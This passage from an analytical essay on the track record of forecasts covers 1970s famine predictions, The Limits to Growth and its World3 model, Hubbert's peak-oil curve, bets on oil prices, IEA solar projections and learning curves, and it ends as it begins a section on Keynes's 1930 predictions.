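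Famines did occur in the 1970s. Bangladesh had one in 1974, close to the Paddocks' date, and estimates of deaths range from the government's 27,000 to about 1.5 million. Hunger also killed very large numbers of Cambodians under the Khmer Rouge later in the decade. In India, a drought in 1972–73 caused about 100,000 excess deaths, according to an estimate by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, cited in Econlib (2014). Even on high estimates, famines killed millions of people during the decade, not hundreds of millions.

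Indian wheat yields rose from about 0.9 tonnes per hectare in the mid-1960s to 1.3 tonnes in 1970–71 and about 1.6 in 1980–81, according to Indian government figures. The wheat crop grew from 12 million tonnes in 1964–65 to nearly 24 million in 1970–71 and 36 million in 1980–81. The population rose by about a quarter between the 1971 and 1981 censuses, from 548 million to 683 million.

Ehrlich's remark about 1971 was therefore not far off, since India still had to import grain after bad monsoons in the 1970s. His claim about 1980 was badly wrong. India had not quite added 200 million people by then, but it did within a few years, and it has since added hundreds of millions more without the mass starvation he expected. In the 1990s India turned down American food aid and began giving food aid to other countries, according to *India's Conquest of Famine*.

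Whether the forecast that "hundreds of millions" would starve in the 1970s was accurate depends partly on what counts as starving. *The Limits to Growth* estimated in 1972 that malnutrition directly or indirectly caused perhaps 10 to 20 million deaths a year. At that rate, 100 to 200 million people would have died this way during the 1970s without a single famine, so the forecast would have been close to a continuation of the existing trend. Ehrlich used this broader measure in 2009 when he suggested that hunger had killed 200 to 300 million people since 1968. That is about 5 to 7 million a year, well below the 1972 estimate, which implies that the problem had shrunk. The forecast that the death rate would rise is easier to judge, and it was wrong.

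### The Green Revolution

The forecasters were wrong mainly about crop yields. Fertiliser makes wheat produce more grain, but traditional varieties have long stalks, so heavily fertilised plants become top-heavy and fall over. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who had worked in Mexico since 1944, crossed local wheat with short-stalked varieties descended from a Japanese one. The new plants stayed upright and put more of their growth into grain. Borlaug's team also bred two generations a year at sites with different day lengths, which produced wheat that could grow at many latitudes.

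India imported 18,000 tonnes of this seed in 1966. The seed alone would have done little, because it needed fertiliser, irrigation and farmers who expected a good price for a larger crop. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* credits policy, technology and markets together. Econlib considers it an exaggeration to say that Borlaug saved a billion lives, since India's population in 1971 was little more than half that.

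The Paddocks had heard of Borlaug's wheat but judged that it would be inadequate to save countries such as India and the Philippines, so their mistake was about the speed and scale of its effect. Simply extrapolating the trend in food production would have served them better. According to the UN data in *The Limits to Growth*, food production per person in poorer countries had been barely constant through the 1960s, so the trend forecast was that it would stay constant. That forecast would have been too pessimistic, but it would not have implied mass famine.

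In 1967, a forecaster could reasonably worry that the new wheat might fail. India had just had two severe droughts, and nobody had ever spread a new crop across a poor country so quickly. A forecaster who put the chance of mass famine at 20 percent would still look sensible now, but Ehrlich and the Paddocks wrote as though it were close to 100 percent.

### Did the warnings prompt the remedy?

People who forecast a disaster can say that their warning prevented it, and sometimes they are right. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain industrial gases would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase those gases out, and the people who negotiated the treaty relied on the science behind the warning.

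The famine books don't meet these conditions. Borlaug had been breeding wheat for more than two decades when *Famine 1975!* appeared, and India had already bought the seed. The books also recommended other remedies. The Paddocks would have cut off food aid to India, and Ehrlich mostly wanted population control. Ehrlich also wrote that people would starve in spite of any crash programme, which rules out the defence that his warning prevented the famine.

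Earlier warnings that officials gave in private are easier to defend. Lester Brown, then a young analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, calculated in 1965 that India faced an imminent famine and risked his career to advise President Lyndon Johnson to act, according to The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine*. Johnson then sent grain in small instalments to push India's government to invest more in farming. But *The global population crisis that never was*, from the conservative think tank AEI, cites the historian Nick Cullather to argue that India was not facing famine in 1965, and that Johnson promoted the idea of a world food crisis because Congress was resisting his plans for food aid.

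The two books deserve little credit on either account. On Brown's, the alarm that mattered came two years before the first book, and on Cullather's, there was no imminent famine to prevent. Alan Berg of the World Bank also noted in *Fear of Trying* (1975), a draft reply to advocates of triage, that warnings about food and population had been around for at least a decade.

In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Paul and Anne Ehrlich accepted that famines had been smaller than they expected. They attributed this mainly to the Green Revolution, which had raised food production faster than most agricultural experts thought likely. They also admitted that the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* were far off, especially in their timing, though they had presented them as aids to thinking and not as predictions. Overall, they still judged the book "much too optimistic about the future". They credited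 it with drawing public attention to population and the environment, but did not claim that it had averted a famine.

A false alarm can also do harm. Demsas (2026) points out in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India into sterilising men who already had several children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help. India's government did sterilise millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under coercion. Indian officials had their own reasons and foreign donors encouraged them, so it is hard to say how much Ehrlich contributed. But the triage the Paddocks proposed would have withheld grain from India, which turned out to need it for only a few more years.

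### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* is easier to defend against the charge that its predictions failed, because its argument depends on how quantities interact rather than on a date. The Club of Rome, an international group of industrialists, scientists and officials, commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team extended a prototype by their colleague Jay Forrester, whose method, system dynamics, simulates accumulated quantities that feed back on one another. Their model, World3, treats the world as a single unit without countries, trade or politics. It simulates population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100.

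Two feedback loops produce growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more of the machines that go into new factories. Both loops work like compound interest. Population grows while births exceed deaths, and capital grows while investment exceeds the wear on existing machinery.

The model also links this growth to things that can run short. Industry supplies farms with tractors, fertiliser and irrigation. If food per person falls below what people want, the model shifts capital into farming, and if the shortage continues, more people die. Factories also use up resources. As the best deposits run out, each tonne of metal or fuel takes more capital to extract, which leaves less to invest in growth. Pollution from farms and factories eventually shortens lives and reduces harvests. Rising income improves health services and, after a long delay, leads people to want fewer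 children.

Some of these links were guesses. The team had almost no data on how global pollution would affect lifespans, so they tried several curves and found that the choice barely changed the overall pattern. They settled on a curve in which pollution has almost no effect at ten times its 1970 level but a great effect at a hundred times.

Growth in the model tends to overshoot its limits because of delays. Pollution does its damage years after its release, and a young population keeps growing for decades after couples start having smaller families. Population and industry can therefore pass the level the earth can support before anything slows their growth. By then they have used up resources that would have supported them later, so they fall instead of levelling off.

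### The standard run and its alternatives

The "standard run" assumes no major change in how people behave or how the economy works. It starts in 1900 with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, and about 95 percent of them remain in 1970. Industry then grows until extraction takes so much capital that investment can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, farming and medicine decline because they depend on it, and the death rate rises.

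The graphs in The Limits to Growth have no vertical scales and an intentionally vague time axis. In the team's later technical report, as summarised by EncycloReader, industrial output and food per person both peak in 2015, population peaks at 7 billion in 2030, and pollution peaks in 2035 at eleven times its 1970s level.

The team then changed the assumptions. Doubling the resources let industry grow larger, and pollution caused the collapse instead. Adding recycling that cut the need for new resources by three quarters gave much the same result. The simulated world reached lasting stability only when they combined such technologies with deliberate limits on population and industry. In one such run, births equaled deaths from 1975 and industrial capital stopped growing in 1990. Average income settled at about $1,800, three times the world average at the time and half the American average.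 When the team delayed similar policies from 1975 to 2000, food and resource shortages returned before 2100.

### What the authors predicted

*The Limits to Growth* called its graphs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". It compared the model to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow, turn and fall, without knowing how high it will go, and said the timing of events in the standard run had no exact meaning. It did make one large claim, that if the growth trends of 1972 continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline in population and industry.

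Critics have often said that the book predicted collapse or exhausted mines by 2000. Most of the supposed dates come from a table of known reserves that is separate from World3. It gives each resource a "static index", the number of years that known reserves would last at the current rate of use. It then allows for growing use with the formula

years left = ln(*r* × *s* + 1) / *r*

where *s* is the static index and *r* is the yearly growth in use. Chromium had a static index of 420 years, and use was growing 2.6 percent a year, so the formula gives 95 years. The last column repeats the calculation with five times the known reserves.

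| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Tin | 17 | 15 | 61 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |

Counted from 1970, the third column would have gold running out in 1979, tin in 1985 and copper in 1991. The Limits to Growth never said that the world would run out in those years, and it warned that actual availability would depend on much more complicated factors, such as ore grades, mining technology and substitution. It did predict that most of the important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, a date that hasn't arrived yet either.

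*The Limits to Growth* is partly to blame for the misreading. It used the table to argue that growth would soon exhaust these materials, and cited rising prices of mercury and lead as early signs. Its fivefold column, meant to allow for new discoveries, has also failed for gold, petroleum and copper. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so they grow when companies explore or prices rise. The table listed 308 million tons of copper. The world has since mined more than twice that much, and known reserves are now about three times the 1970 figure. Tin, which had one of the shortest lifetimes in the table, was one of the metals on which Ehrlich lost his bet.

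*The Limits to Growth* also made a conditional forecast about farmland. It assumed that each person needs 0.4 hectares of farmland and another 0.08 for housing and roads, out of a world total of 3.2 billion hectares. If land needs and population growth stayed the same, it predicted a "desperate land shortage" before 2000. On these figures, the land would run out at about 6.7 billion people (3.2 billion divided by 0.48). The world passed that number around 2007 without a shortage. The forecast's condition had not held, because higher yields had cut the farmland needed per person to roughly half the 1970 figure.

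That makes the central claim hard to score as well. If the world avoids collapse until 2072, a defender could say that the growth trends of 1972 did not continue unchanged. Population growth, for one, has already slowed from about 2 percent a year to less than 1 percent. A conditional forecast is only useful if it specifies in advance how much change would void it, and *The Limits to Growth* does not.

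### The dispute over technology

Economists objected most to how the team treated technology. World3 has no general variable for technical progress, because the team thought that birth control pills, new grains and oil rigs affect the world too differently to combine. They added each improvement separately, usually as a single change in 1975. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research group Resources for the Future, told the US Congress in 1973 that this biased the results, because population, capital and pollution grew exponentially while technology could improve only in steps.

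For chromium, a one-time cut in use to a quarter, the size of cut that *The Limits to Growth* tested, extends the life of the reserves from 95 years to about 146. If users need 2.6 percent less chromium for each unit of output every year, total use stops growing and the reserves last 420 years. Steady progress can cancel the effect of exponential growth, while a single improvement only delays it. Whether progress will stay steady for decades is an empirical question, but *The Limits to Growth* settled it by assumption in its World3 model.

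William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known attack in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), which targeted Forrester's prototype. He argued that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against data, that the model left out technical progress and substitution, and that its birth rate rose with living standards, whereas in real countries it falls. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of the model and compared it with data in which food, crowding and everything else also varied. They said the model as a whole did show lower birth rates in richer conditions.

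The reply is reasonable on birth rates, and the objection is weak against World3, in which richer people want fewer children. But the reply does not answer the complaint about technology. Nordhaus returned to that complaint in 1992, after three members of the *Limits* team had published an update. He estimated that scarce resources and environmental damage would slow economic growth by roughly a third of a percentage point a year, and that ordinary productivity gains would more than offset this.

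Researchers at the University of Sussex objected in 1973 that the results were very sensitive to a few pessimistic assumptions. The *Limits* team replied that the Sussex group had applied "micro reasoning to macro problems" and had offered no alternative model. The team had written in the book that even large changes in the inputs do not usually alter the basic pattern. But according to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), Vermeulen and de Jongh found in 1976 that some parameters were so sensitive that the *Limits* team must have tuned them to get the published results. The 2013 paper describes World3 as a model for exploring ideas, although its authors presented it, and critics attacked it, as if it were meant to predict.

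### Comparisons with data

In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, compared the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He found that the standard run fitted nearly every series well and that the stable-world run did not. He reached a similar conclusion with newer data in 2014.

Population is the easiest series to check. The standard run has 6 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was about 6.1 billion. *The Limits to Growth* reported a growth rate of 2.1 percent, which would have given about 6.5 billion if extended, and elsewhere it mentions an expected 7 billion. World3 therefore beat the trend baseline over those 30 years, which few forecasts from that period did. It has done worse since 2000. The run has population peaking at 7 billion in 2030, but the world passed 7 billion in 2011 and 8 billion in 2022. The run also has industrial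 output per person peaking in 2015, but manufacturing output per person rose by roughly a sixth between 2015 and 2023, according to UN figures.

Gaya Herrington, a sustainability analyst, repeated the exercise with a later version of the model. She was concerned that the standard run, which was based on historical averages, ended in collapse, and she wanted to know whether the world was still following it (Herrington 2022). *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compares four scenarios with data on population, food, industrial output, pollution and other variables. The standard run was no longer among the two closest. One of the two closest assumes twice the resources of the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes unusually fast technical progress and ends in a milder decline. The stable-world scenario fitted worst, but the gaps between scenarios were often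 still small.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust the inputs of the 2005 version of World3 so that its output matched the data as closely as possible. The adjusted model still predicts overshoot and collapse, starting within the coming decade, but most variables peak higher and a few years later than before. The inputs that changed most included the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution does harm.

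### Forecasts that look alike until late

The good fits are weaker evidence for collapse than they appear, because the comparisons mostly cover years in which the scenarios hardly differ. *The Limits to Growth* uses a French riddle about a lily that doubles in size every day and fills a pond on day 30. On day 25 it covers 3 percent of the pond. Someone who expects the lily to fill the pond and someone who expects it to stop at the halfway mark make identical forecasts up to day 29. Measurements through day 25 can confirm that the lily is doubling, but they can't show which person is right.

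World3's scenarios behave in much the same way. Herrington found that her four scenarios diverge much more after 2020, so data up to 2020 could not separate them well. Turner was able to reject the 1972 stable-world scenario because it sets births equal to deaths from 1975, which soon made it differ from the real world. But everyone already knew that governments had not adopted the scenario's policies. The result showed that the world had kept growing, but gave little evidence about what growth leads to.

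The scenarios that Turner and Herrington tested also leave out the forecast most economists would make, which is continued growth with steady technical progress and no collapse. Until about 2015, that forecast would have matched the data on output and food roughly as well as the standard run did, so the standard run's good fit gives little reason to favor collapse over continued growth.

Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Nebel's team varied 35 inputs to match eight data series, according to the commentary *What the World3 recalibration proves, and the one thing it cannot*. Nearly all of those data come from decades of growth. They provide plenty of evidence about how fast capital accumulates, but very little about how the world would respond to severe pollution, which has not happened on a global scale. The decline in the adjusted model therefore depends mostly on the model's structure,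 which the fitting did not test.

The next 15 years should be more informative. According to a summary on Resilience, the standard run implies that total industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s. Output per person peaks earlier because population is still growing. A lasting fall in industrial output, with no war or financial crisis to explain it, would be strong evidence for *The Limits to Growth*, since economists who expect steady progress would have thought it very unlikely. If output per person is still rising in 2040, the 1972 dates will have been wrong by 25 years. Each new calibration can move the peak a little later, though, so testing the model requires choosing one version now and scoring it without further adjustment.

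## Energy forecasts that failed in both directions

*The Limits to Growth* estimated in its reserve table that petroleum would last 20 to 50 years from 1970. Geologists already had a more careful method for predicting when oil production would decline, and it seemed to work for almost forty years. Both pessimists and optimists got oil prices wrong, and official projections for solar power were too low for about two decades.

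### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented his method for forecasting oil production to the American Petroleum Institute in March 1956, in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*. It rests on two facts about any resource that doesn't replenish itself. Yearly output starts at zero and must return to zero once the resource is gone, and the area under a graph of yearly output over time equals the total ever produced. A forecaster who knows past output and can estimate that total must draw the rest of the curve so that the area under it equals the amount left to produce.

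US companies had produced 52.5 billion barrels by the start of 1956. Hubbert estimated the eventual total at 150 billion, which left 97.5 billion. Output was still rising, and the remaining oil also had to supply a long decline, so the peak could be no more than a few years away. Hubbert put it at about 1965. He then tried a total of 200 billion, which added as much oil as eight more fields the size of the giant East Texas field. That moved the peak only to about 1970.

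Hubbert drew these curves by hand, as Deming (2023) points out in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. He later adopted the logistic equation, which describes growth that slows as it nears a limit:

P = *r* × Q × (1 − Q/U)

Here P is yearly output, Q is all the oil produced so far, U is the eventual total and *r* is the early growth rate. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1, so output grows at about the rate *r*. As the oil runs down, the bracket shrinks and growth slows. Output peaks at *r* × U/4, when half the oil is gone, and then falls as quickly as it rose.

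In 1962 Hubbert fitted this curve to US oil output from 1911 to 1961. The physicist Alfred Cavallo reports the results in *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005). The fit gave an eventual total of 170 billion barrels and early growth of about 6.9 percent a year, which implies a peak of 2.9 billion barrels a year around 1967. With a total as high as 225 billion barrels, the peak moved to 1973.

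US output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and then fell for 38 years to 1.8 billion in 2008. A shortage had seemed remote in the early 1960s, when American wells were producing about 7.1 million barrels a day and could have produced another 3.6 million. Hubbert's forecast was much more accurate than a trend baseline, which would have predicted continued growth in the 1970s.

Still, the date that made Hubbert famous came from his higher estimate of the total, and the estimate he thought most likely gave a peak in 1965. The curve fitting also contributed less than it seemed to. When Cavallo refitted the curve with totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels, all of them matched the data almost equally well. With a total of 350 billion, the peak would have come in 1982. As with World3's scenarios, data from the years of growth were hardly enough to distinguish one future from another. Hubbert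 needed a good independent estimate of the total, and most reputable experts at the time gave figures close to his.

Cavallo also credits the economic conditions of the period, including stable markets, fast-growing demand and cheap imports. Fast growth made the predicted peak date less sensitive to errors in the estimate of total oil. When demand doubles every 15 to 18 years, as it did then, even doubling the total delays the peak by less than two decades. American buyers could turn to cheap imports when domestic output stopped growing, so for a few years drillers had little price incentive to look for more oil at home.

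### What shale did to the forecast

After 2008, American companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which pumps fluid into dense rock at high pressure to crack it open. This made it profitable to produce oil from shale. High oil prices in the 2000s had given companies a reason to try, as Simon's theory of substitution would predict. US output passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019. Deming calculates that this was more than 13 times the projected output for that year on Hubbert's lower curve and more than 6 times that on his higher one. A 1956 forecast that output would stay at its 1955 level of 2.4 billion barrels would have been closer than either curve.

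U.S. crude oil output fell when the pandemic cut demand in 2020, and it did not pass its 2019 level again until 2023. It averaged a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion barrels over the year, and should set another record in 2026, according to the EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). By 2021 the country had produced 239 billion barrels in all, compared with the 200 billion that Hubbert had used as his high estimate.

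Hubbert's defenders can reply that his method described only conventional oil, the kind he knew. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) separates conventional from fracked oil and finds that conventional output kept declining after 2008 while fracked output grew rapidly. The defense is fair for conventional wells, but anyone planning refineries or pipelines needed to know total output.

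Hubbert's own paper included evidence that oil output can peak more than once. Output in Illinois rose quickly after 1905, then declined for about 25 years because prospectors had found most of the fields that surface geology could reveal. In 1937 companies began exploring the state with seismographs, and by 1940 output reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert wrote that output could pass through "one or several maxima", yet he drew only one for the United States. Deming concludes that a single curve therefore had little or no predictive value. That seems too harsh for a method that was right for 38 years. But the curve shows only when a known kind of oil will run down with known techniques, not whether a new technique is about to arrive.

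The world forecast failed sooner. Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and predicted a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* reports that world output passed that rate in 1966 and reached 35 billion barrels a year by 2016, although these figures include some liquids that Hubbert left out. Fitting the curve to world output up to 2016 still gives too low a total, about 1,920 billion barrels, with a peak in 2001. By 2016 the world had already produced 1,423 billion barrels and held proven reserves of another 1,707 billion, so the true total was at least 3,100 billion.

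Hubbert didn't expect any of this to leave people without energy. He thought other fossil fuels could replace some of the oil, and he expected nuclear power to supply far more energy than all fossil fuels combined.

### Two bets on the price of oil in 2010

By 2005 many people expected world oil output to peak soon. One of them was Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker whose book *Twilight in the Desert* argued that Saudi Arabia's fields were closer to exhaustion than its government admitted. Oil then cost about $65 a barrel, and Simmons expected the price to more than triple within five years.

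In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010), *New York Times* columnist John Tierney describes calling Simmons to propose a bet. Simmons staked $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 a barrel over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian Simon's widow, each put up $2,500 against him. Tierney admitted to knowing little about Saudi oil and was following Julian Simon's rule of betting against people who predict shortage.

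The price did soar, to $145 in the summer of 2008, but it fell below $50 that autumn, when the financial crisis cut demand, and then recovered. The average for 2010 was just under $80. Tierney converted this to about $71 in 2005 dollars, which is consistent with the roughly 12 percent rise in the US Consumer Price Index over those years. Simmons died in August 2010, and the colleagues handling his affairs agreed that he had lost.

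To win, Simmons needed the real price of oil to rise about 25 percent a year for five years, but it rose by less than 2 percent a year. At even odds, the bet was fair only if the chance of $200 oil was 50 percent. Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* pointed out at the time that someone who believed the forecast could have bet millions of dollars on it in the oil market. Financial contracts that pay out only at very high prices are cheap when few traders expect such prices, so Simmons could probably have found much better odds than Tierney's. The bet may have shown little more than his willingness to lose $5,000 for his argument.

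People worried about depletion replied that Tierney had won because of the recession. Resilience's *The Tierney-Simmons bet* argued that the United States got cheaper oil by using 10 percent less of it per person, while unemployment rose by five percentage points. Murphy, in *Lucky economists, unlucky scientists?*, objected more broadly that both this bet and the Simon–Ehrlich one assumed only depletion would affect prices. Murphy is right that a five-year price is weak evidence of how much oil is left. But Simmons had forecast a price, and a price forecast has to allow for recessions, especially since very expensive oil helps cause them. Murphy also noted that US output was still about 1.5 billion barrels a year below its 1970 peak, a gap that closed within a decade.

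An optimist lost a bet on the price of oil in 2010. In 1999, David South, the forestry professor who had won the timber bet against Simon, offered to bet any economist $1,000 that oil would cost more in 2010 than its current price of $12 a barrel. Nobody accepted, although *The Economist* had recently raised the possibility of $5 oil. In October 2000, with oil at about $30, the economist Zagros Madjd-Sadjadi bet South $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price would fall to $25 by 2010. In January 2010 oil stood at $81, and Madjd-Sadjadi paid South $1,242, the original $1,000 adjusted for inflation. In 2000 dollars, the price of oil had more than doubled, from about $30 to about $65.

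Simmons's pessimistic threshold was 2.8 times the actual price, and the actual price was 2.6 times Madjd-Sadjadi's optimistic figure, so both were wrong by about the same factor. Tierney's rule would have put Tierney on the losing side of the earlier bet. A forecast that the real price would stay the same would have been off by less than 10 percent if made in 2005, but too low by more than half if made in 2000.

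Oil prices are no easier to forecast now. American crude averaged $65 a barrel in 2025, the same dollar price as when Simmons made his bet but only about $40 in 2005 dollars. In January 2026 the EIA expected the price to fall to $52 that year, according to JPT's *EIA predicts near term US production to remain near 2025 levels*. The average through August was $84, about 60 percent higher, because fighting in the Middle East had cut the region's oil exports. By October the agency expected international crude to average $105 in the last quarter of the year, $14 more than it had forecast a month before, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

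### Twenty years of solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, has described its annual *World Energy Outlook* as "the world's most authoritative source of energy-market analysis and projections". The report's solar projections have been too low every year since 2002, according to pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020). The evidence is a chart by Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, which compares each edition's projection with the capacity the world actually added.

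In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how each edition of the projections started from the latest actual figure, which was higher than the year before, and then projected that yearly additions would stay about level. The next edition started from a higher figure and again projected level additions.

The table compares three projections with what happened. Additions are in gigawatts (GW), and a large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about 1 GW. Counts of solar additions vary, partly because some measure the rated output of the panels and others the power that can reach the grid, so the outcomes are approximate.

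| Projection | What the agency projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW a year from 2016, levelling out and starting to decline from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016, nearly 100 GW in 2017, more than 500 GW in 2025 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2018* | A steady decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | At least 450 GW in 2024 and more than 500 GW in 2025 |
| *World Energy Outlook 2024* | Solar generation four times as high by 2030, or growth of about 22 percent a year | Growth of about 30 percent in both 2024 and 2025 |

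Pulse Ghana reported the first of these projections, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* reported the second. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) analyses the third, which was a real change and in which solar becomes the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. Early results suggest that it is still somewhat low, but by much less than the 2016 projection, which was too low by a factor of ten within a decade.

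A forecast of flat yearly additions can pass for a trend baseline because it assumes that the recent rate will continue. But "rate" can mean either the gigawatts added each year or the percentage by which that number grows. From 2015 to 2025, yearly additions grew by more than 25 percent a year, so a forecaster who extended the percentage would have done very well, and one who extended the gigawatts did very badly. Percentage growth can't continue forever, because additions growing at 25 percent a year would soon exceed any possible demand for electricity, so a forecast of flat additions that is repeated every year will eventually be right.

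### Learning curves

Solar panels became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and a learning curve describes how quickly. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant share each time the total number built doubled. As a formula:

cost now = starting cost × (total output now / total output at the start)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, the multiplier is 0.8, so the cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, which is close to the long-run figure for solar panels. At that rate, panels that cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 GW of them would cost $0.80 at 200 GW, $0.64 at 400 GW, and $0.51 at 800 GW.

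The learning curve relates cost to cumulative output, so forecasting the cost in a given year also requires a forecast of output. Assuming flat additions causes the largest errors here. Suppose the world has 200 GW of solar panels and adds 50 GW a year, roughly its position in 2015. If additions stay flat, the total reaches 700 GW after ten years, which is 1.8 doublings, and costs fall by a third. If the total instead grows by 30 percent a year, it reaches about 2,760 GW, which is 3.8 doublings, and costs fall by 57 percent. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, which pushes costs down further. A model that assumes slow growth will therefore project high costs, which will seem to justify the assumption.

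*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) uses forecasting methods that researchers had tested on past data for more than 50 technologies. In such a test, researchers forecast later costs using only the data up to some past year, compare the forecasts with what happened, and repeat this for other starting years. This shows how large the errors usually are for each number of years ahead, so a new forecast can include a range based on the size of past errors.

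Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and the highest was below 6 percent. The cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year.

These tests probably make falling costs look more dependable than they are, because technologies with long published price records are mostly ones that succeeded. The curve doesn't fit every technology: nuclear construction costs rose in several countries as they built more reactors. The data also can't clearly show that production itself lowers costs, because total output usually grows steadily while research advances over the same years. That matters a great deal to a government deciding whether subsidies will make a technology cheaper, but less to someone who only wants to extrapolate its cost.

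### Is a scenario a forecast?

The IEA answers its critics by saying that the *Outlook* presents scenarios, not forecasts. Its central scenario, now called Stated Policies and earlier New Policies, shows what would happen if governments carried out only the policies they had already adopted or announced. If China or India later decides to build far more solar power, that does not make the scenario wrong about existing policy.

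This defence is partly right, because governments adopted many new solar policies after 2010 and editions written earlier couldn't include them. But Spain, Germany and Britain also cut solar subsidies in those years, so a scenario that held policy fixed should sometimes have been too high. Hoekstra's chart shows it was too low year after year. The defence also covers only policy. The agency still had to assume how much cheaper panels would get, and the learning curve was already available for that.

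The agency also publishes an annual report on renewables, and it does call that report's main case a forecast. The forecast for renewable capacity rose 76 percent in two years, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. Some of the increase reflected policies that governments adopted after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the earlier forecasts had also been too low.

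A study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine reported, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for renewables, especially solar, were largely too low. Holding recent conditions fixed works well for total demand, which changes slowly, but fails for something that doubles every three years.

Readers could hold the agency to account by treating its central scenario as a conditional forecast, as with *The Limits to Growth*. After ten years, someone could put the policies that governments actually adopted into the original model and check whether it gives the right amount of solar power. If the result is still far too low, the error is in the model. Without such a test, the agency could use the defence to excuse any miss.

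### Why solar costs were easier to forecast than oil prices

Extrapolating costs worked for solar panels because manufacturers make billions of nearly identical cells, and an improvement in one factory soon spreads to others. Sunlight also doesn't get harder to collect as people use more of it. Oil companies improve their methods too, as they did with fracking, but they use up the easiest deposits as they go, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Way and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas are about the same as they were 140 years ago, despite large swings in between.

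Swings in the oil price made both Simmons's and Madjd-Sadjadi's forecasts fail. New oil fields take years to develop and drivers can't quickly stop buying fuel, so a small shortage raises the price a lot and a small surplus lowers it a lot. Wars, recessions and decisions by exporting governments cause many of these shortages and surpluses, and their timing can't be predicted from geology or a theory of human ingenuity. Someone forecasting oil prices ten years ahead would do better to give a wide range around the long-run average than to pick a direction. For solar panels, the record supports forecasting a falling price trend, with a range that widens over time.

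## Optimistic forecasts from Keynes to Kurzweil

Forecasters who expected solar panels to get cheaper were extrapolating from decades of falling prices. Other optimists tried to predict how new technology would affect incomes, household bills or working hours. The economist John Maynard Keynes did so in 1930, and the American nuclear official Lewis Strauss in 1954. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations in 1967, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a claim about American growth in 2001. Their forecasts of what machines would be able to do were generally more accurate than their forecasts of the economic effects, though Keynes is a partial exception.

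### Keynes on income and working hours

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression was beginning, Keynes asked what economic life would be like in a hundred years. He estimated that in the four thousand years up to about 1700, the average person's standard of living had been at most twice as high in the best periods as in the others. Growth had been much faster since then, and he predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He expected unemployment caused by labour-saving inventions to be temporary.

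In the essay's better-known remark, about working hours, Keynes also thought that people would still want some work to feel content and would try to share out what little remained. He wrote that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might be enough. For Work / Against Work, a website about the history of work, reprints the passage.

Keynes's range of a fourfold to eightfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year. American real GDP per capita is now almost eight times its 1930 level and will probably be slightly above the range by 2030. It is about seven times its level in 1929, before the slump. Britain's is between four and five times its 1930 level, near the bottom of the range.

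The trend baseline did well for the United States and badly for Britain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person grew about 1.8 percent a year in the United States and 0.9 percent in Britain from 1870 to 1929. Over a century, those rates would raise income just under sixfold in the United States, which is inside Keynes's range, but only two and a half times in Britain. For Britain, Keynes's forecast was therefore much better than the trend baseline.

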